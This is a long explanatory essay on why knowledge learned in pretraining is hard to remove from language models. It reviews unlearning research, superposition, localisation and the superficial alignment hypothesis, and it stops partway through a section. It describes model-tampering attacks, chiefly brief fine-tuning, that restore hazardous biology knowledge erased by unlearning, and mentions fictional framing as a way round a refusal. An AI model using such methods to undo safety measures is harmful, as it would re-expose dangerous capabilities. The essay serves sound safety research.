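# Why capabilities acquired in pretraining are hard to remove from a language model

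## What a capability is, and what removing one would mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers first train it on a very large collection of writing, from which it learns grammar, facts, arithmetic, several programming languages and much else that nobody specified. Some of this is unwelcome, such as private details about individuals, or knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove unwelcome knowledge or abilities from a finished model without building a new one. It often appears to work, because the model stops giving correct answers on the topic, but a little further training brings the answers back.

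In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a freely downloadable model from Meta, on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology. It got 70% right. After they applied an unlearning method called Erasure of Language Memory, it got 24%, about the score expected from guessing among four options. They then tampered with the unlearned model in six ways, the most effective of which brought the score back to 71%. Further training was especially effective across the methods they compared, and they report that it can undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps.

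The model probably already contained the biology knowledge when it scored 24%, since sixteen steps seem far too few to teach the subject from nothing. That is still an impression, and turning it into a proper comparison requires defining some terms.

### How training works

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight, and Llama-3-8B has about eight billion weights. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a score for every token that could come next, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

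Training adjusts the weights. The network predicts the next token of some real text, and a number called the loss records how little probability it gave to the token that actually came. Gradient descent then works out, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or a slightly lower value would have reduced the loss, and shifts every weight a little in the better direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

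Here $\theta$ is all the weights together, $L$ is the loss, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the shift. One such update is called a step, and the update rule has no term for topics.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest round of training. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field. It produces the base model. All later training that shapes how the model behaves is post-training. This includes fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct, as in mathematics. Unlearning is usually part of post-training too. It mostly uses the same update rule with a different loss, as did the sixteen steps that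 reversed it.

### Default behaviour, capability and weights

A model's default behavior is weak evidence of what it can do. A chat model may decline to explain how to pick a lock, then explain it when the same request is framed as a scene in a novel. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, through prompting or a small amount of training. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) describe post-training on human feedback as discouraging a model from using unwanted capabilities on common inputs while leaving the underlying capabilities intact.

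A capability, then, is what a model can do once suitably prompted or lightly trained, whether or not it does it by default. Parts of this have exact versions. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present in a model $M$ when its average score $m$, taken over many questions $q$ and many forms of prompt $p$, stays significantly above a baseline $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q,\,p}\left[\,m(M; q, p)\,\right] \geq \tau$$

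The score must also hold when the questions are slightly reworded. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) considers each task separately and requires a probability of success above a fixed threshold, so that a lucky guess does not count. The Llama model answers 24% of the questions on the ordinary test correctly but meets neither condition.

Researchers differ on whether a capability counts as present if it takes training to bring it out. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls a capability latent if it can be brought out by prompting or by steering, which means altering the network's internal activity while it runs. If the model needs explicit training, the paper calls the capability absent. By that standard, much of the biology was absent from the unlearned Llama model, because the best of five prompt-based attacks raised its score only from 24% to 38%. Lee and colleagues use a broader standard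 and elicit capabilities by fine-tuning, since it has repeatedly been among the most effective methods. Their standard seems better for questions about removal, because anyone who can download a model can also fine-tune it, and it would be odd to call knowledge absent when sixteen steps are enough to get it back. But this standard depends heavily on what counts as "lightly trained", because enough training will teach a model almost anything.

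Nobody can simply look up what a model's weights contain. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, stress that a model is not a database and that there is no clean way to find and clear the weights that hold a given item. Researchers have to infer what is there, for example with a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a probe still gave a perfect reading on a test model after an edit aimed at a secret the model had memorised. There is also a formal criterion for the absence of information, based on whether retraining on some facts brings back others.

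### Suppression and removal

Suppression is a change that stops a capability from showing in the outputs while what produces it stays in the weights. A small calculation shows how easily it can happen. The formula that turns scores into probabilities, called softmax, gives token $i$ the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is its score and the sum runs over all candidate tokens. Suppose there are only two candidates, the unwanted answer with a score of 4 and some other token with a score of 2. The unwanted answer then has a probability of 88%. Lower its score to 0 and the probability drops to 12%. But leave its score at 4, raise the other token's score to 6, and the probability is again 12%. A training procedure that looks only at the probability has no reason to prefer the first route. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) raises exactly this possibility,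 that unlearning sometimes drowns a capability out by amplifying something else. Lowering the unwanted score is no guarantee of erasure either, since a late layer of the network can cancel what the earlier layers still compute.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, distinguishes methods intended for removal from those intended for suppression. It treats suppression as the more pragmatic aim, because true removal often means modifying all the weights, which is hard to scale and may harm the model. A method intended for removal can still take the second route in the calculation above.

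Here, removing a capability means changing a model so that regaining the capability takes about as much effort as it would for a model that never had it. (Bogen and colleagues use "removal" more narrowly, to mean eliminating the influence of particular training data on the weights.) Comparing effort requires a baseline, usually an oracle model, which is trained from scratch without the unwanted data. Lee and colleagues define theirs as a model trained on the original pretraining data after a perfect filter has removed everything directly related to the capability.

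Fast relearning is weak evidence by itself that a capability was never removed. A model that can already add may learn multiplication quickly, and one that knows general biology well has a head start on virology. When the experimenters trained directly on the memorised secret, it came back within one to three steps, depending on which part of the network they had edited. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* concludes that "a secret that returns in one gradient step was not removed". That is probably right, and the probe supports it. But a short string is easy to learn, so an inference from speed alone depends on a good estimate of how many steps a model that had never seen the secret would need.

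Training an oracle is often prohibitively expensive at the size of current models. Someone also has to decide what counts as unwanted data, and Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman to show why this is difficult. Leaving out every copyrighted image of the character may still leave photographs of people in Halloween costumes, while leaving out comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would remove far more than intended. An oracle can also still produce unwanted outputs. A model that never saw a certain phone number may produce it from what it has learned about phone numbers in general. An oracle therefore shows how a model behaves when it has not trained on the material, but such a model may still have the capability.

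In practice, unlearning uses two collections of text, a forget set that represents what the model should lose and a retain set that represents what it should keep. *ConceptGuard* (2026) gives the common formulation, in which the forget set is a portion of the training data and the aim is to minimise its influence while preserving performance on the retain set and on general tasks. Lee and colleagues point out that when the target is a capability, both sets are curated samples and need not be parts of the training data. Che and colleagues, for example, used 1,600 passages on biology as the forget set and up to 1,600 from Wikipedia as the retain set. A sample of that size cannot cover all of biology, so a model may come to fail on text like the sample and still keep the rest of its biology capability.

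A relearning test then fine-tunes the unlearned model, often on the forget set itself, and records how fast or how fully the capability returns. Lee and colleagues run the test at several learning rates and keep the worst result, since a defence may hold at one rate and fail at another. Recovery may also be slow because the unlearning broke the model, so testers need to rule this out. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) separates real resistance from such collapse. In the comparison by Che and colleagues, the one method that held the biology score down to 36% under every attack also produced a model that struggled with basic fluency.

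### Facts, bodies of knowledge and skills

Unlearning a date, unlearning virology and unlearning multiplication may be different operations, though people often speak of them as if they differed only in scale. A date fits in a sentence, so a forget set can contain all of it. Virology consists of thousands of facts and the connections between them, and it overlaps with medicine and ordinary cell biology, which the model is supposed to keep. Multiplication is a procedure that also works on numbers absent from the training data. No forget set can contain every product, so unlearning multiplication would mean removing the procedure.

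In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) expect the effect of specific training examples to be relatively straightforward to remove. They expect general knowledge shared by many documents to be harder to remove, and abilities that arise from combining several basic competences to be hardest, because no particular examples are responsible for them. They describe knowledge as typically localised and capabilities as more widely distributed through the weights. They also worry that a model that has lost its knowledge of security exploits may rebuild it from basic programming concepts.

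The ordering is plausible, but it rests mostly on an argument about which training examples one can identify as responsible, and the memorised secret shows that a single item can also survive an edit. *ConceptGuard* also describes unlearning cautiously, as a candidate solution. Some researchers treat skills as a separate problem. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) reports methods that cut performance on a target skill, such as coding or elementary mathematics, by more than 80% in relative terms, with less than a 10% drop in general knowledge. These results measure only outputs, so they would look the same whether the skill was removed or suppressed.

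### The argument in four steps

The case for expecting capabilities from pretraining to resist removal runs as follows.

1. Pretraining keeps whatever helps to predict the next token. It does not select by topic, so wanted and unwanted capabilities arrive together.
2. Those capabilities share weights, because one piece of internal machinery can serve many kinds of text.
3. Post-training changes little of this. It mostly alters which capabilities the model shows.
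4. Later edits therefore tend to suppress a capability and leave its basis in place.

Few people dispute that pretraining selects for prediction, since the loss measures prediction. Developers can choose the training text, but Lee and colleagues consider precise filtering impractical at the required scale, and *ConceptGuard* says that filtering out a dual-use concept would also remove its benign uses.

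It is also widely accepted that capabilities share weights, but how much they share is an open question. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) says that hazardous and benign tasks share vocabulary and reasoning pathways, so unconstrained updates against the hazardous tasks spread through shared weights and damage the benign ones. Yet its method depends on finding directions inside the network that belong to the benign tasks, which would make little sense if the two were completely mixed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses gradient routing, a training method that encourages unwanted capabilities to gather in one part of the network, which developers can later delete. If this works at scale, the sharing is partly a result of current training methods.

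The claim about post-training is much more contested. Its strong form is the superficial alignment hypothesis, according to which a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent improvements in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new skills or sharpens old ones. The argument about removal largely holds even if post-training adds new capabilities, because it depends on post-training leaving the old ones in place. However, a capability created by reinforcement learning might be stored differently and might be easier or harder to remove.

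The conclusion about suppression requires two assumptions beyond the other three claims. Shared weights explain why deleting a capability would cause damage elsewhere. Suppression follows only if unlearning also penalises that damage, through the retain set, and if the smallest change that achieves forgetting while avoiding the damage usually alters the outputs and little else. The second assumption is a guess about what gradient descent finds, and only experiments can test it. Barez and colleagues think the evidence already favours it for methods based on fine-tuning, which they say typically mask capabilities. The pattern was still visible in September 2026, when *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* reported that two variants of a standard method lost 27 and 30 percentage points of their apparent forgetting after a modest amount of relearning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and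 Security* is more cautious, calling it contested whether any published method truly removes knowledge from the weights.

Newer methods do better on some tests. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares models that start from nearly the same forget-set accuracy and finds that relearning recovers less knowledge when its proposed addition is used. This is progress, but removal requires matching the oracle. Lee and colleagues report coming close to that by training a fresh network on the outputs of an unlearned model. Their result doesn't contradict the argument about edits, because their method trains a new network instead of editing the old weights.

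## How pretraining acquires capabilities together and stores them in shared weights

The argument starts from the claim that pretraining keeps whatever helps to predict the next token. If a network gives probability $p$ to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token, measured in bits, is

$$\ell = -\log_2 p$$

Each halving of the probability costs one more bit. Training minimises the average over all $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ of the training text:

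$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log_2 p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Suppose a page of geography contains the words "the capital of Burkina Faso is", and the network gives "Ouagadougou" (treated here as one token) a probability of 0.02. Its loss on that token is 5.6 bits. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls by 4.6 bits, to 1 bit. The loss falls by the same amount if the page is instead from a lock-picking manual, the next token is the name of a tool, and training raises that token's probability from 0.02 to 0.5.

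The topic has no effect on the size of the correction either. Gradient descent needs the slope of the loss with respect to each token's score $z_i$, which is, apart from a constant factor,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i} \propto p_i - y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the token that came and 0 for all the others. When the right token has a probability of 0.02, the upward push on its score has size 0.98. At 0.5 the push has size 0.5. Badly predicted tokens pull hardest on the weights, whatever they are about.

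Memorising some unwelcome facts lowers a network's training loss a lot. If the network can only guess a ten-digit phone number, its loss is 3.3 bits per digit, or 33 bits in all, and general knowledge about phone numbers doesn't reduce this by much. To predict the number well, the network has to memorise it, and training favours this if the number appears on enough pages.

How much a pattern affects the average loss therefore depends heavily on how often it appears. Learning a fact that saves 4.6 bits but comes up once in a million tokens lowers the average loss by 0.0000046 bits. An improvement of a hundredth of a bit on every token lowers it about two thousand times as much. Because the network has a limited number of weights, learning common patterns may leave too little capacity for a rare one.

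### Rules that a network learns and then loses

In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) observed a small network of 11.5 million weights that learned a pronoun rule and then stopped following it. They gave the network openings such as "Sue cried because" and compared the probabilities of "she" and "he" as the next word. The name makes "she" correct, but "he" is more common in the web text used for training. After 925 of 4,400 training steps, the network chose correctly on 94% of the test items. By step 3,500 its score on these items was near zero, although it still answered correctly when the name was a boy's. The training text had not changed and still contained evidence for the rule.

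The phenomenon's name comes from *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), which used "ungrokking" for a related effect, in which a network that has learned a general rule loses it when training continues on a dataset below a critical size. Li and Sreedhar saw a network lose its general rule within a single run, on a dataset that stayed the same.

Whether a network kept the rule depended on the text it was trained on. All nine networks trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories in which girls' names and "she" often occur together, kept the rule. None of the networks trained on web text did, though one came close. The two collections differ in many other ways, so Li and Sreedhar also edited the stories. For a second rule, they changed "an" to "a" before vowels in a chosen share of cases and changed nothing else. Accuracy on "an" fell from 0.96 to 0.67 when they changed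 half the cases, to 0.29 when they changed three quarters, and to zero when they changed them all. Accuracy on unrelated rules barely changed.

They describe the loss as displacement, meaning that a competing pattern outgrows the rule. After a girl's name, the networks with the most stories available for training typically ended up giving "she" about 40 times the probability of "he", while those with the most web text gave "he" about 1.7 times the probability of "she". This looks like the softmax calculation in which one score stays the same and another rises past it. But in the web-trained networks, the name's gender also became hard to read from the internal activity at the point where the network predicts the pronoun.

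Li and Sreedhar tried to reverse the effect by adding sentences with girls' names and "she" to the web text, up to three times as densely as in the stories, but no network recovered the rule in a way that passed their controls. Concentrating the extra sentences early in training, before the usual collapse, did not help either. This fits poorly with their claim that frequency determines whether a network keeps a rule, because by their own count the enriched web text favoured the rule far more strongly than the stories did. One possible reason is that the added sentences used different names from the test, so the network had to generalise across names. They also did not test relearning on a finished network, so the experiment does not show how quickly the lost rule would come back.

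The effect also depends on model size. Li and Sreedhar ran the same test on saved checkpoints of Pythia, a family of openly available models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights. The smaller models also learned the pronoun rule and then lost it. The smallest lost the most, and the collapse had disappeared by 410 million weights. Llama-3-8B is about twenty times that size. No one has repeated the text-editing experiments on larger models, and Li and Sreedhar tried but failed to predict the model size at which the rule survives.

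Pretraining is indiscriminate about topics, but a model does not retain everything it learns. This forgetting probably does little to remove unwelcome capabilities, because the models that cause most concern are large and subjects such as biology are not rare. Biology articles make up about 3.7% of the tokens in the English Wikipedia.

### Why subjects arrive together

Text that teaches something dangerous shares most of its vocabulary, facts and methods with text that teaches something useful. A buffer overflow, for example, is a bug that lets a program write past the end of the memory reserved for it. A tutorial on fixing buffer overflows has to explain how they arise, and an attacker needs the same explanation. A weight update that lowers the loss on the tutorial will usually also lower it on a guide to exploiting the bug, because predicting either text requires knowing how programs lay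 out memory.

This also means that a model may acquire a dangerous capability even when the dangerous text is left out of its training data. Li and Sreedhar cite two 2024 experiments, one by Patil and colleagues and one by Misra and Mahowald, in which researchers withheld all direct examples of a grammatical construction from the training text. The models still learned the construction from related ones. Grammar is easy to infer this way because almost every sentence carries some evidence about it. A laboratory protocol with a dozen exact temperatures and timings is much harder to infer from related text. So a model might well learn the general part of a dangerous capability from permitted text but still lack the specific details. How much this matters depends on which of the two is harder for someone who wants to misuse the capability to get elsewhere.

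Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, provide some evidence about how neighbouring subjects overlap inside a network. They trained six language models of 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia, sorted into biology, related subjects (medicine, chemistry and earth science) and everything else. On the text labelled as biology, they used a variant of gradient routing from *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) for a share of the training steps that ranged from none to all across the models. The larger the share, the more separate biology was from the rest, which they checked by measuring how far apart the internal activity for different subjects lay.

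Biology moved away from the remaining articles, and about two thirds as far from the related subjects. The related subjects and the remaining articles also drifted apart slightly, although the method had treated them identically. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that articles on medicine and chemistry contain unlabelled biology, which moved along with the labelled biology. If they are right, removing every article labelled "biology" would have left a fair amount of biology in the training text.

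They then applied three standard unlearning methods to all six models. At the same level of forgetting, the models whose biology knowledge was most separate lost about a quarter as much on other subjects as the ordinary model under two of the methods. Under the third, they lost about three quarters as much, and the margins of error overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues point out that the training method may have changed something besides the separation. But the data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout, so this is better evidence than the usual comparison between an easy and a hard topic. The results also suggest that the degree of sharing depends partly on how developers train a model.

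### Overlapping directions

The sharing has a geometric side. At each layer, a network represents its input as a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers. Researchers often model this arrow as a sum of features, where a feature is some property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. If feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ and direction $w_i$, the arrow is

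$$h = \sum_i f_i\, w_i$$

A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another. A network that represents more than $m$ features has to let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks that had to pass five features through two dimensions. When many features were active at once, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When features were rarely active, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. The overlap then does little harm, because two features seldom interfere if they seldom occur together. Most subjects are rare in this sense, since a typical page is about neither virology nor medieval law.

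Superposition differs from the simpler case in which a network spreads information over many neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, with two features in a plane. If each feature lies on its own axis, each neuron responds to one feature. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles. Switching off one neuron would then damage both features, but someone who knew the directions could delete either feature without affecting the other. Removing a spread-out feature is therefore mostly a problem of finding its direction. In superposition, feature directions overlap, so deleting one feature also affects others even when its direction is known.

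Three features in a plane are enough to show this. Place their directions 120 degrees apart, each with length 1:

$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The inner product of any two feature directions is $-\tfrac12$. We read off a feature by taking the inner product of $h$ with its direction and setting negative results to zero. When only feature 2 is active, with strength 1, the inner products are $-\tfrac12$, 1 and $-\tfrac12$. Setting the negative values to zero recovers the feature strengths exactly, so a plane can hold three features as long as only one is active at a time.

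Now delete feature 1 by removing from every arrow its component along $w_1$. What remains of the other two is

$$w_2' = \left(0,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_3' = \left(0,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

Each now has a squared length of $\tfrac34$, down from 1, so the reading for feature 2 when it is active alone drops from 1 to 0.75. The deletion does more damage when features 2 and 3 are active together. Before it, each gave a reading of 0.5, which was weak but detectable. After it, their directions are exactly opposite and cancel, so an input with both features gives the same readings as an input with neither.

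No arrangement of three directions of length 1 in a plane has less total overlap than this one. In general, for $d$ such directions in $m$ dimensions, Shi and colleagues give the bound

$$\sum_{i \neq j} \langle w_i, w_j \rangle^2 \;\geq\; \frac{d\,(d-m)}{m}$$

Dividing by $d$ shows that deleting one feature's direction removes, on average, a total of at least $(d-m)/m$ of squared length from the other features. For three features in a plane, this bound is a half, the sum of the two quarters just calculated.

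In a wide layer the same loss spreads over far more features. Take 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3-8B, and suppose they hold ten times as many features, spaced as evenly as possible. Deleting one direction then removes 9 units of squared length from the others in total, or about 0.02% from each. But a subject like virology presumably takes up many directions, and deleting 400 of them would remove about 9% of the squared length of the other features on average. The loss is also unlikely to be even. If the features for medicine lie closer to those for virology than the features for poetry do, medicine will lose more. Wybitul and colleagues found more damage to the subjects closest to biology, although their unlearning methods also made no attempt to protect those subjects.

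These figures illustrate the geometry and do not measure any real model. Nobody knows how many features a large model has, and losing length need not reduce ability, because later layers may compensate. Researchers also have to estimate a trained model's features, and Shi and colleagues describe methods that score well on some common tests even when the estimated directions have barely moved from a random starting point.

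### Looking for a capability in order to cut it out

*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal essay by one of the researchers behind the distillation experiments of Lee and colleagues, argues that networks "don't organize themselves by capability" but learn weights that are useful for prediction, and that these weights support many behaviours at once. If so, there is no module to take out and no reason to expect removal to be easy. This expectation is reasonable, but researchers can test it by looking for such a module.

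Early attempts focused on single facts. Causal tracing, a method from 2022, starts with a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", which the model correctly completes with "Seattle". The experimenter adds random noise to the words "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" drops sharply. The experimenter then copies the internal activity of one layer, or a few neighbouring layers, from the original run into the noisy one. If the probability recovers, those layers presumably carried the fact. An editing method called ROME used such results to choose a layer, then changed that layer's weights to rewrite the fact.

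Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing a fact to a layer helps predict whether an edit at that layer will work. For 652 facts stored in GPT-J, an openly available model with six billion weights, they compared the tracing result at a layer with the success of an edit there. Tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that editors usually changed, yet edits to the usual layers still worked. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. In other versions of the task, including one that erased the fact instead of replacing it, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

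Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information stored in others. That would count as suppression here, since the original fact could remain in the layers that weren't edited. Their results cover only short factual prompts and fairly small models, but *SoK* describes a later experiment with a similar result for unlearning. In that experiment, updating randomly chosen regions of the weights worked as well as updating the regions identified by localisation.

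Location may still matter for removal, because both comparisons judged success by the model's outputs, which can be changed from many places in the model. Testing whether removal depends on hitting the right weights requires knowing which weights hold the information. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) met this requirement by putting the information in chosen weights. It took 1,200 invented people, with phone numbers and email addresses, from an existing collection, split them into six groups, and assigned each group its own randomly scattered 5% of the editable weights. It then continued the pretraining of two open models, with one billion and seven billion weights, and let text about a group change only that group's weights.

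Boglioni and colleagues next tried to remove the details of three of the groups with existing unlearning methods, and checked which weights the methods had changed. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right set shows more sign of targeted change than a randomly chosen weight from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, while a method given the location of the right weights scored 0.915. Yet the existing method stopped the model from giving the addresses almost as well as the other method did.

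The difference appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on other people's details and then asked for the forgotten ones, up to 200 times per person. The method that used the known location leaked the fewest email addresses, even though its unlearning procedure was very simple. But for phone numbers and driving licences, the best existing method worked equally well. Knowing the location clearly helped in some cases, but it does not seem to have been necessary in all of them.

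LACUNA is also an unusually favourable case because its experimenters stored the facts to be forgotten and the facts to be kept in separate weights, which ordinary training does not do. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary model may not store its memories very locally. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) is similarly cautious, and treats evidence about location as one input in choosing which weights to update.

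Localisation has had some success in models where nobody planted the information. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the layers in which a model looks up a fact from the later parts that extract the answer. An edit that changes only the extraction leaves the fact in the network's internal activity, and an attacker may find another way to get it out. Edits to the lookup layers were more robust than edits to the places that causal tracing picked out. Hase and colleagues' negative result may therefore reflect the limits of causal tracing more than those of localisation in general.

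Shi and colleagues describe another success, using SHIFT, a method Marks and colleagues published in 2025. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise people's professions from a language model's activity, using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. A person then read descriptions of the 67 directions that mattered most in a small model, Pythia-70M, and switched off the 55 that seemed unrelated to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the group with the worst results rose from 24% to 76%. Switching off 55 random directions had no effect. In a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, accuracy rose only from 18% to 50%, though retraining the classifier after the edit raised it to 93%.

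That is good evidence that one can find an unwanted cue and separate it from a wanted one. It is much weaker evidence that one can delete a model's knowledge of virology, because the cue was a single attribute and the annotator knew what to look for. The edit also changed the network's activity while it ran and left the weights as they were, so anyone with a copy of the model could leave the edit out.

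Removing a concept can also damage a model's output even when the directions are right. Shi and colleagues describe tests by Cassano and colleagues (2026) of published methods that erase a concept from an image generator by pushing the activity backwards along the concept's direction. Between 43% and 61% of the resulting pictures had visible flaws, compared with 1% or 2% before the edit. For one of the methods, the share of flawed pictures fell from 57% to 16% when they used the same directions only to detect the concept and then replaced the affected patches of the image. The directions were accurate enough to find the concept, and most of the damage came from how the method used them.

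The most successful edit to the weights themselves targets text that a model has memorised word for word. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) worked with OLMo-2 7B, a model whose training text is public. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given 64 tokens of it, reproduced the next 48 exactly. Their method uses curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. The loss on a single memorised passage rises sharply in certain directions, but these differ from passage to passage, so they look flat when curvature is averaged over a lot of text. Directions that the model uses for many kinds of text keep a moderate curvature throughout.

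Merullo and colleagues therefore split the weight matrices into components, ranked them by average curvature and deleted those with the lowest curvature. The model then recited far less memorised text, including passages they had not targeted. Compared with a recent unlearning method, the edit was about as good at suppressing the targeted passages, much better at suppressing the others, and less harmful to general prediction. The model could still reason logically and answer questions from a text supplied in the prompt, but it got consistently worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts without such a text.

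Merullo and colleagues suggest that the edit damages arithmetic, which might seem a general skill, because arithmetic and factual recall both depend on specialised directions that the model uses for little other text. If so, parts of these capabilities are more separable than they would be if the weights were fully shared. But the edit sorts the weights by how widely the model uses them, not by subject, so it cannot delete facts about virology while keeping facts about geography.

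## How little information post-training adds

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, post-training mostly selects among the capabilities a model acquired in pretraining rather than rebuilding them. The hypothesis's first supporters cited evidence that relatively few examples, or a short prompt, could turn a base model into a passable chat assistant. If the hypothesis is right, post-training is less likely to remove unwanted capabilities as a side effect than it would be if it rebuilt them.

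### A thousand examples or a fixed prompt

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment training teaches it which formats to use when it answers people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment training. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts with good answers, totaling about 750,000 tokens. Three quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest themselves.

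Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other chat models. They rated its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an earlier OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 sample conversations to the training set, the share of excellent replies in live dialogue rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty conversations can hardly teach a model to converse from scratch, so the base model probably had most of the ability already.

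In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured how alignment training changes a model's choice of tokens. They had the chat version of Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 questions and, at each position, checked which tokens the base model ranked highest after the same text. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Names and facts mostly matched, and the tokens that differed most were words such as "However", "Here" and "cannot", which open an answer, organise it or introduce a warning.

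The URIAL method replaces post-training with a prompt. It puts the same 1,011 tokens, made up of general instructions and three example answers, in front of every question. With this prompt, the base model Mistral-7B scored 4.63 out of 5 in ratings by OpenAI's models, while its official fine-tuned version scored 4.44. The weaker Llama-2-7B scored 4.33 with the prompt, slightly below the 4.47 of its chat version.

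The token comparison understates the effect of post-training. At every position, the base model continued an answer that the chat model had written up to that point, so it never had to write a whole answer itself. Even so, a mismatch at 22% of positions means that about 45 tokens differ in a 200-token answer, and a single wrong digit can spoil a calculation. Lin and colleagues say that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need tuning. Both teams relied mainly on ratings of how good an answer seemed, which depend on style as well as correctness.

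### Task complexity

The early evidence came in different units, so it was hard to tell whether 1,000 training examples held more information than a prompt of 1,011 tokens or a few thousand retrained weights. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) convert all three into bits in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*.

They start from a task $T$, which consists of a range of possible inputs $x$, a distribution $p$ that determines how often each input comes up, and a rule $S$ for scoring answers. For school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score of a program $P$ is its average over the inputs:

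$$\text{score}_T(P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\,S(x, P(x))\,\right]$$

The complexity of the task at a target score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \left\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \geq \delta\right\}$$

Conditional complexity is the same minimum when the program may also use a model with weights $\theta$, whose own size does not count:

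$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \left\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\right\}$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the program with access to the model. The difference between the two lengths measures how much information the model contains about the task:

$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

For example, a program that names the capital of any country without using a model has to contain a list of about 195 countries and their capitals. The list has some 3,000 letters, or 15,000 bits at 5 bits per letter, though compression would shorten it a little. With a language model, the program needs little more than the prompt "The capital of [country] is", which takes about 100 bits, and a few lines of code. The model therefore contains most of the information the task requires.

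In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many tasks of practical interest need a long program without a pretrained model, but only a short one if the program can use such a model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score they can reach at each program length, without fixing how short the program must be or how high it must score.

### Turning examples, adapters and prompts into programs

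In the experiments, a program is a Python script together with any data or extra weights it loads. Its length is the total number of bits, not counting general software libraries.

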